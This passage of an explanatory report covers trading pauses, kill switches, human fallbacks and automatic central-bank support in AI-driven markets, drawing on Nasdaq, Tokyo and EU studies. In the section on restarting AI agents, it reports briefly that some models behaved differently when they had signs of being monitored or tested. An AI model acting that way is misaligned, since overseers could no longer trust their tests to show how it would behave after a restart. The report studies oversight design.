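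Using these differences, Kasahara and Yamada estimated that a pause reduced volatility over the next half-hour by about 31% and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. A simple comparison would have given the opposite result for volatility, because big news causes both pauses and turbulent trading.

The two studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that had pauses with one that didn't, so their estimate includes the behaviour of traders who expect a pause. Kasahara and Yamada compared shares within a market that already had pauses. They argue that other changes in the US market between the two periods may have distorted the Nasdaq result. Some of the paused shares may also have been in more trouble to begin with, because until the US rule began to change in 2013, a pause required a 10% price move, while the comparison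 cases had to move only 5%.

The Tokyo result also comes from a narrow set of cases, in which a slightly tighter or looser limit decided whether trading paused. The limits were typically only 1.5% to 3% from the previous price. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently been falling, especially when the whole market was down, which is when exchanges most need it. The Nasdaq study does not cover the worst conditions either, because it excluded pauses followed by another within two hours. That would rule out many of the halts of 24 August 2015.

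European evidence falls in between. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined a sample of 10,000 financial instruments on EU trading venues in 2016. After circuit breakers acted, volatility was lower, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. The study found no harm to how prices adjust to information. All three studies suggest that traders can work out a new price despite a pause, but their results differ on whether trading is calmer afterwards.

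### Is a pause long enough for people?

Hautsch and Horvath found that prices on Nasdaq settled soon after a pause began, and concluded that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. Tokyo doesn't fix the length. A pause there ends as soon as new orders bring the matching price back within the permitted range, and if that doesn't happen, the exchange widens the range every three minutes. On 13 March 2020, during the COVID-19 crash, Toyota's orders would have matched at 5,850 yen at 9:00 a.m., well below the permitted range. Trading began at 9:09, after the third widening, at 5,926 yen, without anyone at the exchange having to choose the price.

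The median pause in Tokyo lasted three minutes. During pauses, traders who thought the price had moved too far sent orders in the opposite direction, and these reversed about 14% of the initial move. Three minutes is long enough for an alert dealer to send such an order, but a program can send one within milliseconds, and neither study shows how many of the orders came from people.

People may need longer when they have news to digest. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* examined halts that Nasdaq called because of company news. When shares reopened the same day after five minutes of quoting, the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled and volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level. The gap did not change significantly, and volatility rose much less, when shares reopened the next day after 90 minutes of quoting. Traders waiting for a next-day reopening also had a night to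 read the news, so the longer quoting period may not explain all of the difference.

Five minutes is enough for a trader to cancel an order or make a new offer, but rarely enough for an exchange's staff to find out why a share has crashed. Making every pause long enough for staff to investigate would prevent investors from exiting their positions and give them more reason to sell before the next pause. A better arrangement is a short automatic pause that a person can extend for a specific reason, such as a pending company announcement.

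### When stopping does harm

Refusing an order usually does little damage, but stopping a system that other people depend on can do a lot. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record some members' concern that using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system could also impede payments across the financial system.

Suppose bank A owes £50 million to bank B, which will use the money to pay bank C, which will use it to pay bank D. If a kill switch stops the system that sends A's payments, £150 million of payments fail to arrive, although A owed only £50 million. In a calm week, this might be a nuisance. But in a crisis, markets treat a missing payment as evidence that the bank is insolvent, as Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, points out in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was writing about cyberattacks, but a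 payment blocked by a kill switch looks the same to the bank waiting for it.

A trading program with no open positions can stop safely, but a bank's cash-management program can't stop safely for long, because the bank's debts still fall due. Some programs are safe to stop at one moment but not the next. If a trading program has just bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell futures to protect against a fall, stopping it leaves its owner with all the risk of the shares.

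If a system can't be stopped safely, something else has to take over when a limit stops it. A bank could block new trades but let payments it already owes go out, or it could hand the work to a simpler program or to its staff. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion" and argues for separate markets that preserve a human fallback. But a fallback needs enough capacity. If a system makes 50,000 payments a day and a clerk can check 200, the bank needs 250 clerks, or a list of which payments to make first.

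Restarting an AI agent is also harder than restarting an ordinary program. Brunnermeier explains that engineers can record what goes on inside a neural network and still be unable to say why it made a complex decision. Testing the agent before a restart may not show how it will behave afterwards, because in some experiments models behaved differently when they had signs that people were monitoring or testing them. Those experiments don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. It would still be prudent to bring an agent back with much lower limits and raise them gradually, so that a mistaken decision to restart does little harm.

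### Central-bank help that arrives automatically

Halting activity doesn't help a bank that is running out of cash. The usual remedy is a loan from the central bank, and officials normally decide when to lend. They may have very little time. In March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day, according to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026).

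In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect AI to make crises even faster. When a shock arrives, each bank must decide whether to hold or sell its assets, and the first to sell gets the best price. If AI makes that decision, a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. This is a forecast, and firms still supervise most of their AI closely.

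One proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to facilities that supply cash or securities automatically when market indicators reach set thresholds. Large firms that aren't banks might need access too. To protect the central bank, borrowers would have to provide collateral on terms agreed beforehand and would receive less than its market value, a reduction known as a haircut. Such a facility is a static automatic safeguard, but it supplies money instead of stopping trade.

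The promise of help can work before anybody uses it. Suppose a bank can sell its bonds today for 88. If it waits, they will be worth 95 if other banks also wait, but 70 if the others sell. With a probability *p* that the others sell, waiting is worth 95 − 25*p* on average, which is better than 88 as long as *p* is below 28%. Now suppose the central bank will automatically buy the bonds if their price falls to a set level:

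| Price at which the central bank buys | The bank waits if the chance of others selling is below |
|---|---|
| No support | 28% |
| 80 | 47% |
| 85 | 70% |
| 88 | 100% |

If the central bank supports the price at 88, the bank has no reason to sell first. If all the banks know this, none of them sells and the central bank may not have to buy anything. But if officials need three hours to approve the purchase and the sell-off takes one, banks will act as though there were no support. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore think keeping a human in the loop could make a crisis more likely.

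*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* offers some indirect support. It simulated bank runs in which language-model agents chose whether to leave their deposits in a bank. The bank failed in 77% of cases on average, but in only 26% when depositors could form coalitions and commit to staying. This shows that credible commitments can influence such agents. But the depositors made these commitments to each other, so the result doesn't show that an automatic central bank facility would influence them too. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument also relies on AI acting as a rational maximiser, which language models don't always do.

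Traders can also exploit a known trigger. Suppose the bonds are worth 80 but trade at 86, and the central bank buys at 85. Large holders could sell a few to push the price down to 85, then sell the rest to the central bank, which would lose 5 on each. Banks might also buy riskier bonds because they expect the support. To discourage this, central banks have often kept the terms of their help vague, a practice called constructive ambiguity. Danielsson (2025) notes in *AI and financial stability* that they still prefer to decide case by case.

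Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) defended openness in an earlier column, *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability*, arguing that if a public rule prevents the run, banks hardly ever need the facility and have little opportunity to abuse it. They accepted that a badly designed rule would invite gaming. Haircuts would help in the example above. If the central bank lent 75 against each bond instead of buying it at 85, a holder couldn't profit by walking away from the loan and leaving behind a bond worth 80. But a bank that needed 85 in cash would still be short.

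Ambiguity may not work well against AI. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, so only genuine randomness would stop them from predicting the response. An authority could publish the general terms of its support and randomise the exact trigger, but that would make the promise less reassuring. Suppose a bank fails if its bonds fall below 82. Guaranteed support at 85 would save it. If the support price were equally likely to be 80 or 90, the bank would have a 50% chance of failing in a run, which would give it a reason to sell early. A published trigger with strict collateral terms therefore looks better for preventing runs than an uncertain one.

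Officials would still have to choose which assets qualify and set the haircuts. After the facility had lent, they would have to find out whether each borrower was merely short of cash or insolvent, and decide when to withdraw the support.

### Staying ready for rare events

People get little practice at managing halts that rarely happen. Before March 2020, US circuit breakers had not halted the whole market for more than 22 years, so someone could have worked at an exchange for two decades without managing such a halt. Kasahara and Yamada's sample, by contrast, contains 77,528 pauses at the morning opening over 1,763 trading days. Traders in Tokyo therefore have plenty of practice at responding to pauses, with an average of 44 each morning.

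Frequent alarms cause a different problem if nearly all of them are false. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 needs action and an employee sees 20 a day. A real alarm then comes about every 50 working days, after the employee has dismissed hundreds of others. Citigroup's staff also received a large number of alerts during the mistaken trade of 2022 and escalated none of them. Sending staff only the alarms that require a decision would help.

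Skills can also disappear because fewer people acquire them. In the 2025 slides, Danielsson warns that automation can remove junior jobs in risk management and operations, which weakens oversight over time. Danielsson offers no measurements of this effect, but the reasoning is plausible. The people who can judge whether to restart a system often learned how it works in junior jobs, so a bank that cut those jobs might not notice the shortage of skills until these people retired.

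Some members of the AI Consortium think that keeping a human in the loop will become harder as agents move from back-office work to dealing with markets. In June, members suggested wargaming, or simulated crises, as an alternative where human supervision isn't practical. Exercises can also prepare people for decisions they rarely face, such as whether to reopen trading when a price feed is out of date. A bank could run some of its payments through its fallback system one day a month to test the system and keep staff familiar with it.

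Exercises can also show how long the automatic part of the response has to last. If staff take 40 minutes in a drill to diagnose a fault and switch to the fallback, a safeguard that restarts the faulty system after five minutes does so too soon to help them. The 30-minute rule for nuclear operators similarly allows for the time people need to respond.
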